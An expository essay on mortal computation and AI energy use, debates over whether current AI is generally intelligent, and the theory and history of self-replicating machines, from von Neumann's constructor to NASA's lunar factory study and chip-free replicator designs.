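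Ororbia and Friston cite 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A human brain running at 20 watts would take more than 7,000 years to use that much. The brain's advantage looks smaller when we account for copies of the model, because one training run provides the knowledge for every copy, although each copy needs more energy to run. The energy used for training would run about 370 brains from birth to age twenty, but each person would have to learn everything from the beginning.

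Learning is a harder problem for mortal hardware. Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from an error in the output and works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to it. This requires a record of each layer's activity as the network produced the output. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) points out that an analogue chip has to convert its signals to digital form to store them, and that this conversion accounts for most of the chip's area and power use. Hinton's alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, runs the network forwards on real and false examples. Each layer learns to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones, so no error signal has to be sent backwards through the network.

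Forward-forward learning is less effective than backpropagation, and noise builds up as signals pass through analogue circuits. The 2025 paper addresses the noise with artificial neurons that switch fully on or off, partly at random. Networks of these neurons were about as accurate as forward-forward networks with continuous values. This result is encouraging for low-power chips, but it does not show that such chips can match the digital systems that run today's leading AI.

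Ororbia and Friston give mortality a wider meaning than Hinton did. They hold that intelligent behaviour cannot be separated from persisting in an environment that could destroy the agent. They build on Friston's free energy principle, according to which an organism persists by reducing the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses, by changing its predictions or by acting on the world. They call mortal computation "a crucial pathway" to AGI, though elsewhere they say only that it "may be necessary".

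Their wider meaning combines two properties, knowledge that is lost when the hardware dies and the ability to self-repair, but a system can have one without the other. An analogue chip whose knowledge dies with it does not repair itself, and it has no more at stake than a laptop. An AI population that ran its own mines and chip factories would maintain itself, yet its software would remain easy to copy. So the energy argument, even if it is right, supports hardware that learns in place but gives no reason to think that intelligence requires self-repair.

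### What AI can do on hardware that others maintain

If general intelligence needs a self-maintaining body, AI on ordinary chips should hit limits that more training does not remove. In early 2022 Roli and colleagues wrote that each success in AI was still confined to a fairly narrow domain, and that a program that plans tasks, for example, usually cannot recognise faces in photographs. Single models now plan, write, program and interpret images, so narrowness no longer supports their view as it did then.

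In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that machines already have general intelligence "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports. They judge machines by increasingly demanding evidence, much as people judge one another. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, the basic level requires literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues think that the leading language models have reached the expert level. They place revolutionary scientific breakthroughs above that level but do not require them for general intelligence, and few humans achieve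 them either.

The mathematics is particularly awkward for Roli and colleagues, who used mathematical insight as an example of something that is not algorithmic. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared the work to stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch. An olympiad problem also requires an idea that nobody has given the contestant. If a program can earn a gold medal, either programs can have such insights or people can solve these problems without them. Still, the organisers choose problems with known solutions. A research mathematician also has to decide which questions deserve years of work, and an olympiad does not test that.

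Other tests are closer to the coconut example. In a puzzle game with unstated rules, the player has to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning. In a long programming task, an AI agent has to run its program, work out why it failed and try something else, often with tools meant for another purpose. Success at such tasks is evidence against the claim that algorithms cannot find new uses for things.

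These scores need careful interpretation, however. A model may have been trained on similar problems, and its score can depend heavily on the memory and tools that engineers build around it. Tests also tend to cover work that a computer can mark. Because a person has designed the game or assigned the job, even a perfect score would not show that the machine can choose what is worth doing.

Critics of the *Nature* article object that it compares people and language models only by their outputs, even though engineers designed the models to predict text and nobody fully understands how human minds work. This is a fair objection to calling the two kinds of intelligence the same, but it is a weaker argument for a limit on what machines can do, because knowing how a machine works does not show that it will fail.

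The models still have gaps, such as the weaknesses in learning on the job and long-term memory that Cotra noted. A new employee improves over months because the work changes the employee's brain. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use. It can make notes and read them later, but notes are a clumsy substitute for a skill. Engineers can train the model further on what it has done, but this can damage older abilities.

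Hardware that learns in place, as mortal computers would, might help a machine learn continuously, but self-repair has no obvious connection with continuous learning. A chip could learn continuously while technicians replaced its power supply, and a robot could rebuild its own arm without learning anything. To show that self-maintenance matters, researchers could compare two robots with the same learning system and training, only one of which had to manage its own energy and damage. If that robot coped better in unfamiliar places, the result would support Man and Damasio's prediction. Researchers would then need to repeat the test with simulated energy and damage to find out whether the real body had made the difference.

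## How a machine can copy itself, in theory and in the laboratory

Whether or not intelligence needs a self-maintaining body, machines could outlast the people who make them only if they could make more machines. Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could make another as complicated as itself. Bacteria do this when they reproduce, but there is an old reason to doubt that machines can. A machine that builds another seems to need a full description of its product plus the equipment to carry the description out, which would make it more complicated than its product, as a lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts. If that were true of every machine, each generation would be simpler than the last, until one was too simple to build another.

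### Von Neumann's design

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts of eight kinds. Four kinds produce, combine or block signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that shortens when it receives a signal, a tool that welds parts together and a tool that cuts them apart. The machine would identify each part by touching and testing it. If a part shortened, for example, it would be a muscle. The machine's instruction tape would be made of the same girders. A side piece attached at a joint would represent 1, and a bare joint would represent 0.

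Write φ(X) for the tape that describes a machine X. The design has three units:

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the tape as it goes.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape mark by mark, whatever the tape describes.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order and releases the finished product.

None of these can reproduce alone. Joined together and given the tape that describes A + B + C, they can:

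1. The machine starts with one tape: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. C switches on B, which turns the one tape into three.
3. C switches on A, which uses up one tape in building a second A + B + C. There are now two machines and two tapes.
4. C attaches one tape to the new machine and cuts it loose, which leaves two complete copies of what was there at the start.

In his lecture, von Neumann had B make only two tapes. That gives the offspring a tape but leaves the parent without one. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, pointed out that a third tape fixes this.

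A reads the tape as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. To see why both are necessary, suppose A had to build the whole offspring, including its tape, from instructions. Say the machine's description takes m symbols and the whole tape is L symbols long. If it takes at least one symbol to describe each symbol on the tape, then L must be at least m + L, which is impossible however long the tape is. Von Neumann's tape describes only the machine, and B copies the tape for the offspring, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. Programmers use the same method to write programs that print their own text.

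Von Neumann preferred to give a machine a tape rather than have it inspect itself and copy what it found. He considered a machine tool that would examine an object and list its parts and their connections. But the parts of a machine connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of the ones already listed, whereas a tape is a chain and can be copied link by link.

Von Neumann could give the machine its own description without circularity because he specified A and B before choosing which machine to describe. A can build any machine from its description, including A + B + C, and B can copy any tape.

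The design also allows evolution. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any extra equipment, the offspring will have D even though the parent did not. A random change to the tape's description of D produces a different D, which later generations inherit. A change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make equally or more complex ones. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts.

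Five years after the first of these lectures, James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, and biologists went on to find a similar arrangement in cells. Ribosomes do the constructor's job, working from RNA copies of genes. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, matches the copier with RNA polymerase, the enzyme that makes these RNA copies. The enzymes that copy the whole chromosome before a cell divides are a closer match, because the daughter cell inherits their copy. Chromosomes hold only the plan. In an interview for the archive Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner credited von Neumann with getting this right and said the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had been wrong to describe chromosomes as both the plan and the builder.

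The match is not exact. A cell doesn't use up its DNA by reading it, and it grows and splits instead of assembling a second cell beside itself. The design also starts with a complete machine, so it doesn't explain how the first one could have arisen.

### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann never worked out the details of the machine made of girders and muscles. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, calls his description very informal. He put his effort into a more abstract version that he could treat mathematically, set on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. At every step, a fixed rule determines each square's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The machine is a pattern on this grid, and it reproduces by making the same pattern elsewhere.

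Von Neumann died in 1957 with the design unfinished, and Burks showed how to complete it. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation, with slightly different rules. The machine occupies 6,329 squares, its tape is 145,315 squares long, and it takes about 63 billion steps to copy itself. In 2008 William Buckley published a version that follows the original rules.

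These results show that self-replication involves no logical contradiction, so anyone who claims that machines can never reproduce needs an argument from physics, engineering or economics. Grid models cannot test such arguments. Sipper and Reggia (2001), in *Go Forth and Replicate*, explain that researchers like these models because they can ignore energy and physical construction and concentrate on the flow of information. A machine on the grid makes a new part by changing the state of an empty square, so it never runs out of material, and its parts never wear out.

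*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the early work, notes that the version with physical parts has no provision for fuel or energy and no system for maintaining itself, so outside damage could easily stop it. Von Neumann also assumed a supply of finished parts. He said this assumption threw away half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. He warned against choosing parts that could already do too much, because then "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". But if the parts were single atoms, he would have had to explain chemistry before he could discuss reproduction.

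Lano's model is closer to physical matter than a grid is, but it still relies on major simplifying assumptions. He designed six kinds of small machine that sort blocks, copy a tape, read it and build what it describes, and he simulated each on a computer. The machines consist of five types of block: one dissolves after use, one is inert, one recognises other blocks, one glues them together and one expands to push them. Some types come in several variants, such as pushing blocks that face different ways or expand at different moments, so Lano estimates that the machines need about 16 kinds of block in all. He assumes that the blocks float without gravity or friction and never rotate, that joined blocks never come apart, and that the supply is essentially unlimited.

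### Machines that have copied themselves

The first physical replicators appeared in the late 1950s. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose cut wooden blocks in two shapes that could hook together in either order. He put loose blocks in a channel too low for them to pass one another and shook it from side to side. The blocks collided but never joined. When he added a hooked pair before shaking, it tilted the blocks that hit it so that they could hook together, and more pairs formed in the same order as the first. Penrose later built more elaborate blocks that could copy longer chains. He was thinking of how the earliest life might have reproduced.

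Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, used a model railway to demonstrate self-copying. One kind of car carried instructions in a mechanism inspired by the punch card, and another could detect passing cars and switch the points. Jacobson joined one of each and parked the pair on a siding. As loose cars came round the main line, the pair diverted one of each kind onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the instructions were already in every car of the first kind, so the railway did not copy them. Jacobson described a version that would copy them but did not build it. He called such models "simple assemblies of complex parts" and said that living things were the reverse.

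Viktor Zykov and colleagues in Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University built the best-known replicating robot from cubes about ten centimetres across. The university described how it worked in *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). Each cube contained a motor that swivelled one half against the other, electromagnets for gripping other cubes, and the complete program for replication. A stack of four cubes bent over and set its top cube on the table. The remaining three then fetched more cubes from feeding stations and added them to the first. A robot could not reach over another of its own height, so the unfinished copy helped by standing itself up. Replication took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The researchers put the cubes at the feeding stations, and the robot drew power through contacts in the table.

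That is about eight times as fast as *E. coli* doubles in nutrient broth, but a bacterium has to make every part it adds, while the cubes came with their motors and processors already inside.

The Cornell robot also found its next part in a known place. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Saul Griffith and colleagues instead built blocks that could copy a pattern from parts that arrived at random. *Machines making other machines* (2005) compares this with a cell copying DNA from molecules that drift past. The blocks floated on an air table, like pucks in air hockey, and came in yellow and green. The team copied strings of five, such as yellow-green-green-yellow-yellow. Two blocks latched together when they collided in the right position. Each then checked its neighbour's colour and let go if it was wrong, as Live Science's *New 'Biological' Robots Build Themselves* reports.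 This check served the same purpose as the proofreading *E. coli* does when it copies DNA.

In his doctoral thesis, *Growing Machines*, Griffith (2004) proved that a string of square tiles joined at their corners can fold into any flat shape made of square pixels, using four tiles for each pixel. He also found a similar method for solid shapes. He demonstrated the flat version by folding strings into the letters M, I and T. A factory that worked this way would copy a string and then fold it into a useful object, much as a cell makes a protein by folding a chain of amino acids. Griffith showed the copying and the folding separately, but he did not build a string that folded into a machine for making more tiles.

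The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath. A RepRap is a 3D printer that prints many of the plastic parts for another RepRap. It starts from plastic filament, a far simpler supply than motorised cubes. But a person has to add the motors, electronics and metal parts and put the new printer together.

| What was copied | From which parts | How long it took | What came from outside |
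|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's hooked pair of blocks, 1957 | Wooden blocks in two shapes | No fixed time, since it depended on chance collisions | Shaped blocks, the first pair, the channel and the shaking |
| Jacobson's pair of railway cars, 1958 | Two kinds of car with built-in controls | Depended on when the right cars came past | Finished cars with their instructions, the first pair, track and power |
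| Cornell's four-cube robot, 2005 | Identical cubes with motors, magnets and processors | Two and a half minutes | Finished cubes at feeding stations, and power through the table |
| MIT's string of five blocks, 2005 | Programmed electronic blocks in two colours | No fixed time, since it depended on chance collisions | Finished blocks, the first string and the air table |
| Many of the plastic parts of a RepRap printer, 2008 | Plastic filament | Many hours of printing, plus assembly | Motors, electronics, metal parts, power and a person to assemble them |

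### Why the parts matter

Other engineers disagreed about how much the Cornell robot had achieved. Gregory Chirikjian, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, objected in Weiss's report for *Science News* that the robot put complex parts together in a trivial way. He would have been more impressed by a robot that turned simple parts into something more complex. Moshe Sipper acknowledged this limitation but thought the approach opened up useful lines of research.

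In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle suggest measuring this by dividing the number of bits needed to describe the replicator by the number needed to describe an average part. A low ratio means that most of the complexity was already in the parts. The order of five blocks in two colours can encode only five bits, and the program inside each block must be much longer than that. The four Cornell cubes were identical, so their order held no information. The genome of *E. coli*, at two bits per base pair, holds more than nine million bits, while the largest of its 20 amino acids has only 27 atoms. The ratios depend on how one writes the descriptions, but no reasonable choice would bring the cubes' ratio close to the bacterium's.

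The difficulty of replication seems to depend on how much more complicated the finished machine is than the parts supplied to it. This gap was small for the Cornell robot because its parts were already complex. Penrose's blocks had no motors or electronics, but they could replicate because a hooked pair is hardly more complicated than a loose block. The gap is also very small for xenobots, tiny robots made of frog cells, which replicate by gathering loose living cells into clumps. RepRap closes more of the gap than the others, since it turns plain plastic into precisely shaped parts, but it makes only some of its parts and assembles none of them. No machine in the table started with simple materials and finished with a complete copy of something complicated.

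Even simple-looking parts can take a great deal of work to design. Nathaniel Virgo, Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues built replicators from plastic pieces with magnets inside, which floated on an air table. They point out in *The Elongation Catastrophe in Physical Self-Replicators* that such pieces need very specific shapes. The same is true of molecules that carry information, and such specific molecules are hard to produce without natural selection. In the plastic model, people shaped the pieces. Penrose likewise put much of his ingenuity into carving blocks that would hook together only when a pair was already present.

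Lipson treats self-replication as a matter of degree. He and Bryant Adams argued that how well something replicates depends on its surroundings. Rabbits, for example, replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and hardly at all in deep space. By this standard, the Cornell cubes replicate well on a powered table with someone to restock it. But this comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that the cubes are supplied with finished parts, while rabbits grow their own organs from food.

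### Robots that repair themselves

Von Neumann noticed that engineers designed computers to stop at an error so that someone could find and correct it, whereas an organism usually carries on, working around the damage and repairing it later if it can. He thought that something as complex as an organism would not run for a millisecond if it had to stop for every error.

Robots can now do some of this. In 2006 Bongard, Zykov and Lipson described a four-legged robot that detected from its own movements that part of a leg was missing and worked out a new way to walk. It did not replace the missing part, so its recovery was closer to surviving neurons taking over from dead ones in a brain than to a cut healing.

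Modular robots can go further by replacing a broken part. Lipson proposed that robots on Mars could carry spare cubes and swap them for defective ones. Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University later developed the idea in *Robot metabolism* (2025). Their modules are bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnets at their ends. Loose bars crawled together to form triangles and stars, and some of these folded up into tetrahedra. One tetrahedron added an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. A robot of this design can also shed a broken bar and take a working one from its surroundings or another robot.

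The name compares this with how an animal eats. An animal digests its food into small molecules and builds its tissues from them, whereas the Columbia robots take in finished bars that already contain motors, electronics and batteries. They can rearrange the bars but can't make them. If the supply stopped, they could go on for a while by taking bars from broken robots, but the number of working bars would fall to zero. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency rules out this kind of survival because it depends on a stockpile.

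### Towards simpler parts

Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, wants to build replicators from much simpler parts. His *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design* (2019) describes a planned machine that would assemble copies of itself from about 20 kinds of part. He models it on the cell, which makes muscles, motors and sensors from 20 amino acids that do little individually. Each part would likewise have one simple property, such as conducting or insulating. He compares the parts with Lego bricks, which align themselves as they click together, so a child can build a tower more accurate than the child's own hand movements. The child can also remove and reuse a misplaced brick. A machine made this way could correct its mistakes without very precise tools.

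*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), by Amira Abdel-Rahman, Gershenfeld and colleagues, describes robots made of the same kind of block that they assemble into larger structures. Planning software decides when building more robots first would get a structure finished sooner. Gershenfeld said at the time that a fully autonomous self-replicating version was still years away. Even then, someone would have to make the blocks.

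Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories in which robots build other robots had never existed outside fiction. This claim is too strong if it refers only to assembly, since the Japanese company Fanuc has long used its own robots to assemble new ones. But other companies and many people supply Fanuc's factory, and its robots do not mine the metal or make the chips.

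In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore had proposed a machine that would copy itself starting from raw materials. His "artificial living plant" would take what it needed from air, water and soil, refine it with energy from sunlight, make its own parts and then assemble them as von Neumann's machine did. Moore thought that the logic was solved and that the chemical engineering would be hardest. The machines would have to be small or thin, because the energy needed to build one grows with its mass, while the sunlight it collects grows only with its surface area. He estimated that the project would take five to ten years and cost 50 to 70 million dollars if it went well, or several decades and hundreds of millions if it did not, but nobody has built such a plant in the seventy years since.

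## How much of itself a factory can make

Moore's artificial plant remained a sketch. NASA's 1980 summer study produced a more detailed design. For the study, 65 scientists, engineers and other specialists met at the University of Santa Clara in California.

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the summer study nearly left out self-replication. The year before, a NASA working group had considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. This would take 6,000 years if the machines made only solar cells, but less than 20 if they also made more machines. The study's leaders still decided to avoid full self-replication because they considered it too controversial. In the third week, Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, insisted that someone examine it. Four participants, Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen,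 left their team to do so, with about seven weeks remaining.

### The lunar seed

In the design that Freitas and Gilbreath published, a 100-ton seed lands on the Moon and unpacks over a year into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig soil from a circular pit around the disc and carry it to chemical plants, which separate the minerals and use hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements. Furnaces and moulds turn these into parts made of aluminium, magnesium, iron, steel and basalt, and lasers trim the parts that must fit closely. Assembly robots build the parts into machines. Other robots carry the machines to the edge of the disc to enlarge the factory, or use them for repairs. A roof of solar cells supplies the electricity and grows with the factory beneath it.

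| Part of the seed | What it does | Estimated mass in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | Show the robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical plants | Extract elements from the soil | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Fabrication | Makes parts | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, warehouse and transport | Builds, stores and moves machines | 2.1 to 3.2 |
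| Mobile robots | Install and repair machines | 4 |
| Central computer | Directs the work | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The highest estimate for fabrication is about 150 times the lowest. The low total leaves out the study's bracketed figure of 3 tons for making electronics.

The team chose the 100-ton figure before designing the factory, partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed that much. It also fell between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for factories that copied only some of their parts and 433 tons for a factory on an interstellar probe. They also picked a trial value of one year for the seed to make 100 tons of its own components, then estimated what each part of the seed would have to weigh to keep up that pace. Because the estimated total ranged from below 100 tons to above it, they considered the factory's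 feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated", but they warned that the numbers were "only crude estimates". The agreement makes 100 tons a reasonable guess for the equipment they thought of, but the estimate leaves out anything they overlooked. A second design in the same chapter, for a factory that would build separate copies of itself, might need gigawatts of power, compared with 1.7 megawatts for the disc.

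The team estimated that the factory's computer would need to store 272 billion bits, more than a third of them for a map of the landing area. That is about 29,000 times as much as the *E. coli* genome holds, but it is only 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Nobody has written such a description yet, though it would now be easy to store.

The team proposed to work towards the factory in four phases. In Phase A, a robot arm would build another arm from supplied parts, and the copy would have to build a third to show that it had inherited the ability. In Phase B, the arm would also build other products. In Phase C, it would receive only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so it would need machines to make parts, and it would have to make the parts for those machines too. In Phase D, it would receive only soil and ores. The Cornell robot belongs in Phase A because it started with finished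 cubes. NASA's next leadership decided not to fund the plan.

### What closure requires

Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish three kinds of closure. A factory has matter closure if it can carry out every operation on materials needed to build a copy of itself, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct all the work. A lunar factory run from Earth by human operators could have matter and energy closure but not information closure. The team accepted that a real factory might work this way, at least in part. They also considered having people live in the factory and help it reproduce, and pointed out that an industrial economy with people in it already replicates.

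Closure also depends on quantity and speed, so a list of what a factory can make is not enough to show whether it can reproduce. Suppose a copy of a factory needs 10,000 ball bearings. The factory has qualitative closure for bearings if it can make every type the copy uses. If it can recover only enough chromium for 6,000, it lacks quantitative closure. If it has enough chromium but makes only 20 bearings a day, the job takes 500 days, and the factory lacks throughput closure if it is supposed to copy itself in a year.

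The team proposed designing a factory with full closure by asking a set of questions. Can the system assemble all its machines, make all their parts, extract all the materials and mine all the minerals? Can it also move, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything? Wherever the answer is no, the designer adds a machine. The new machine has parts of its own, which may require more machines, so the designer asks the questions again. Once every gap is closed, the designer does another round to remove surplus capacity. The team thought this would work but called it cumbersome.

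### Whether the parts list ends

Adding machines to make the parts of other machines could go on forever. Whether it does depends on r, the average number of new kinds of part that each existing kind requires. A kind of part adds three new kinds if making it takes a tool with three kinds of part that the factory doesn't yet make, and none if the existing tools can make it.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) mention a Japanese plan from the 1970s for a factory that would make about 2,000 different parts with a crew of ten instead of about 750. Suppose that a self-copying factory starts with a list of that length and that r is 0.9. The 2,000 kinds require 1,800 new ones, which require another 1,620, and so on. The total is

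N = 2,000 + 2,000r + 2,000r² + ... = 2,000 / (1 − r)

The list ends at 4,000 kinds of part if r = 0.5, 20,000 if r = 0.9, and 200,000 if r = 0.99. If r = 1, every round adds another 2,000 and the list never ends. A modest error in r can therefore make the difference between a large factory and an impossible one, and none of these studies measured r.

In practice, r should fall from round to round. A lathe can make parts for many machines, including other lathes, so a growing share of the parts needed in later rounds should already be on the list. General-purpose tools make r fall faster than single-purpose tools do. Cells need few new tools because the ribosome makes nearly every protein, including its own.

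*Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), as summarised by Freitas and Gilbreath, argues that a finite set of machines can make all its own parts. If someone took apart every machine in existence, they would find a finite number of parts, many of them alike. A finite number of operations could make those parts, and one machine can often perform several operations. The conclusion is correct, and the world's industry, which makes its own machines with people's help, is an example. But the argument doesn't show whether such a set would weigh 100 tons or billions of tons.

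### Getting the elements out of the soil

A factory that starts from soil also has to find the right elements in it. Freitas and Gilbreath measure how hard this is with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of product. For a single element it is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction of it that the factory manages to recover. If an element makes up 5 percent of the product and 0.5 percent of the soil, and the factory recovers half of it, then R = 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.005) = 20. Each kilogram of product takes 20 kilograms of soil.

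The study assumed that the lunar factory would recover 93 percent of every element, which is probably optimistic for rare ones. The soil of the Moon's dark plains is about 13 percent iron, so a machine that was half iron would need only about 4 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine. The same soil contains only about 14 parts per million of copper, so a machine that was 1 percent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. A factory that extracts the elements one after another from the same soil needs only as much as the scarcest element requires, so the copper would determine how much the robots had to dig. A designer can avoid this by replacing the copper with a more common material. The lunar factory would make its wire from aluminium, which is common on the Moon, and insulate it with spun basalt.

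The team calculated R, the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of product, for three lists of ingredients. R was 2,984 for a list reflecting all the materials that American industry used in the 1970s (84 elements), 1,631 for a list of 28 elements based on what Americans consumed in 1968, and 45 for the lunar seed's 18 elements. A 100-ton copy would therefore take 4,500 tons of soil with the seed's ingredients and nearly 300,000 tons with those of American industry. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would supply more than 90 percent of the materials by mass, so most of the soil would be dug to supply the rest.

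Living things would do badly by this measure on the Moon. The team included the human body for comparison, and a kilogram of it would take more than 107 tons of lunar soil, a total that depends on whichever element is hardest to obtain. Carbon alone would take nearly 1.9 tons, because it makes up about 18 percent of the body but only about 100 parts per million of the soil. On Earth, plants get their carbon from the air. The extraction ratio therefore depends on the place as well as the machine, and a factory that could barely get its materials on the Moon might get them easily on Earth, where ores concentrate many scarce metals.

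The ratio R covers only elements, so a factory can have complete materials closure and still be unable to make some of its most important parts. For example, lunar soil is about 20 percent silicon, so silicon hardly affects R, but making computer chips takes much more than a supply of silicon.

### Vitamin parts

Engineers call the parts that a nearly self-replicating factory must import "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that animals must get from food. Freitas and Gilbreath cite studies from 1979 and 1980 that found that certain kinds of manufacturing in space could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. The remaining 4 to 10 percent might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. None of the factories in those studies had to copy itself, which would have been harder.

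Importing these parts makes sense for a single factory. At 4 percent, a 100-ton copy needs 4 tons from outside, so people get 25 tons of factory for every ton they send. But the imports grow as fast as the number of factories. By the fifth doubling, total imports exceed the mass of the original factory. After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, and if each makes another copy, they need 4,096 more tons, slightly more than all the earlier copies needed.

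Measuring closure by mass also hides how much the imports matter. A factory with 96 percent closure still can't make a working copy of itself without the other 4 percent. If the imported parts are its microchips, it depends on the outside world for the component an AI needs most.

### Starting with cruder machines

One solution is to import less as the industry grows. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in a journal in 2013) proposed landing machines on the Moon that could not copy themselves. Each generation of machines would build a different kind for the next, and later generations would gradually take over the work of the factories on Earth.

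The first set of equipment would weigh 7.7 tons and include five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. People on Earth would control the robots. Because signals take about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, the operators would work in a simulation, and the robots would copy their actions as closely as possible.

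The second generation of machines would be worse than the first. They would be made from poor alloys, so they would be two and a half times as heavy, and their electronics would still come from Earth. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting again from the machines of the 1700s, except that the later inventions already exist. The third generation would make its own circuit boards but import the chips. The fourth would build clean laboratories and lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but this equipment would still contain chips from Earth. By the fifth, chips would be made on the Moon, less dense than Earth's but good enough for the machines there, and the sixth would import nothing.

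The cheaper version of the plan lands 12 tons from Earth on the Moon over about 20 years and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots there. If the machines work at full speed, the industry reaches 40,000 tons and up to 100,000 robots, but it needs 41 tons from Earth. Metzger and colleagues assumed that launching a kilogram to low orbit cost about 10,000 dollars and that landing a kilogram on the Moon required four kilograms in low orbit. At that price, launching the 4,096 tons of vitamin parts would cost about 160 billion dollars, compared with about half a billion for the 12 tons in the cheaper plan.

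All of this comes from a spreadsheet, and Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough". They left out the cost of developing the machines and employing the operators. Their main results assume printers that make half a kilogram of parts an hour, several times the speed of commercial printers at the time. At the commercial speed, a generation might need ten years to build the next one, although casting parts in moulds would help. If the robots took three times as long to assemble a machine, the landed mass would rise to 83 tons unless the generations lasted longer. If there were sunlight for 40 percent of the lunar month instead of 70, the final industry would be less than a tenth of the size.

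The treatment of electronics is a more serious weakness. The model sets targets for the share of its electronics that the lunar industry makes itself: 90 percent in the third generation, then 95, 99 and 100. Metzger and colleagues expected that after a couple of decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. They did not derive the percentages from a list of the tools and chemicals involved. The model therefore assumes that full closure is possible, and shows how quickly an industry could grow if it got there and how expensive it would be to fall short.

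They also questioned whether a factory needs to copy itself. No company or industry builds a complete copy of itself. Each supplies others and buys from them, much as species depend on one another in an ecosystem. A single laboratory on the Moon could therefore make chips for every factory there. Sharing the laboratory would save a lot of equipment, but it wouldn't shorten the parts list, because some machine in the network would still have to make each part of the lithography machines.

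### Doing without chips

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, tried to shorten the parts list enough that a factory could make everything on it. In *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), he ruled out modern chips. A plant that makes them costs around 10 billion dollars and uses about 30 processes and a large stock of chemicals, and he considered such a plant "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. He argued that closure is possible only if the design uses as few materials, parts and processes as possible.

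He proposed replacing the transistor with the vacuum tube, in which a heated wire gives off electrons inside an empty glass or ceramic envelope. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, and a factory could make them from a few materials. The same technology could also turn concentrated sunlight into electricity, so the factory would not need solar cells. For control, he proposed simple circuits modelled on neurons. A circuit with two of these artificial neurons steered a small robot around obstacles, although he had not yet printed such a circuit.

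Ellery argued that a 3D printer able to make a complete electric motor, with its sensors and controls, could make almost any machine, because lathes, pumps, drills, excavators and 3D printers all depend on motors. His group's first printed motor had plastic parts that rubbed too much. A metal version worked but turned only about once a second. The group then switched to a conventional motor and printed the steel layers of its core, but had not yet printed a whole motor.

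A factory that could print a complete motor would still need hard cutting tools and accurate bearings to build a lathe. Ellery accepted that printers don't remove the need for other machine tools. His tubes and light sensors need tungsten, nickel and selenium, which are scarce in lunar soil, and he hoped to find them where metallic asteroids had struck. He saw "no fundamental hurdles", but expected the later work on organisation, control and logistics to be as hard as making the components.

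He also left one gap open on purpose, as a safety measure. The factory would use chlorine to make silicone plastic and would recycle the chlorine, but the Moon has very little of it, so the first supply would have to come from Earth as salt. Each new factory would need its own supply of this vitamin, so people could stop the factories from multiplying by withholding it.

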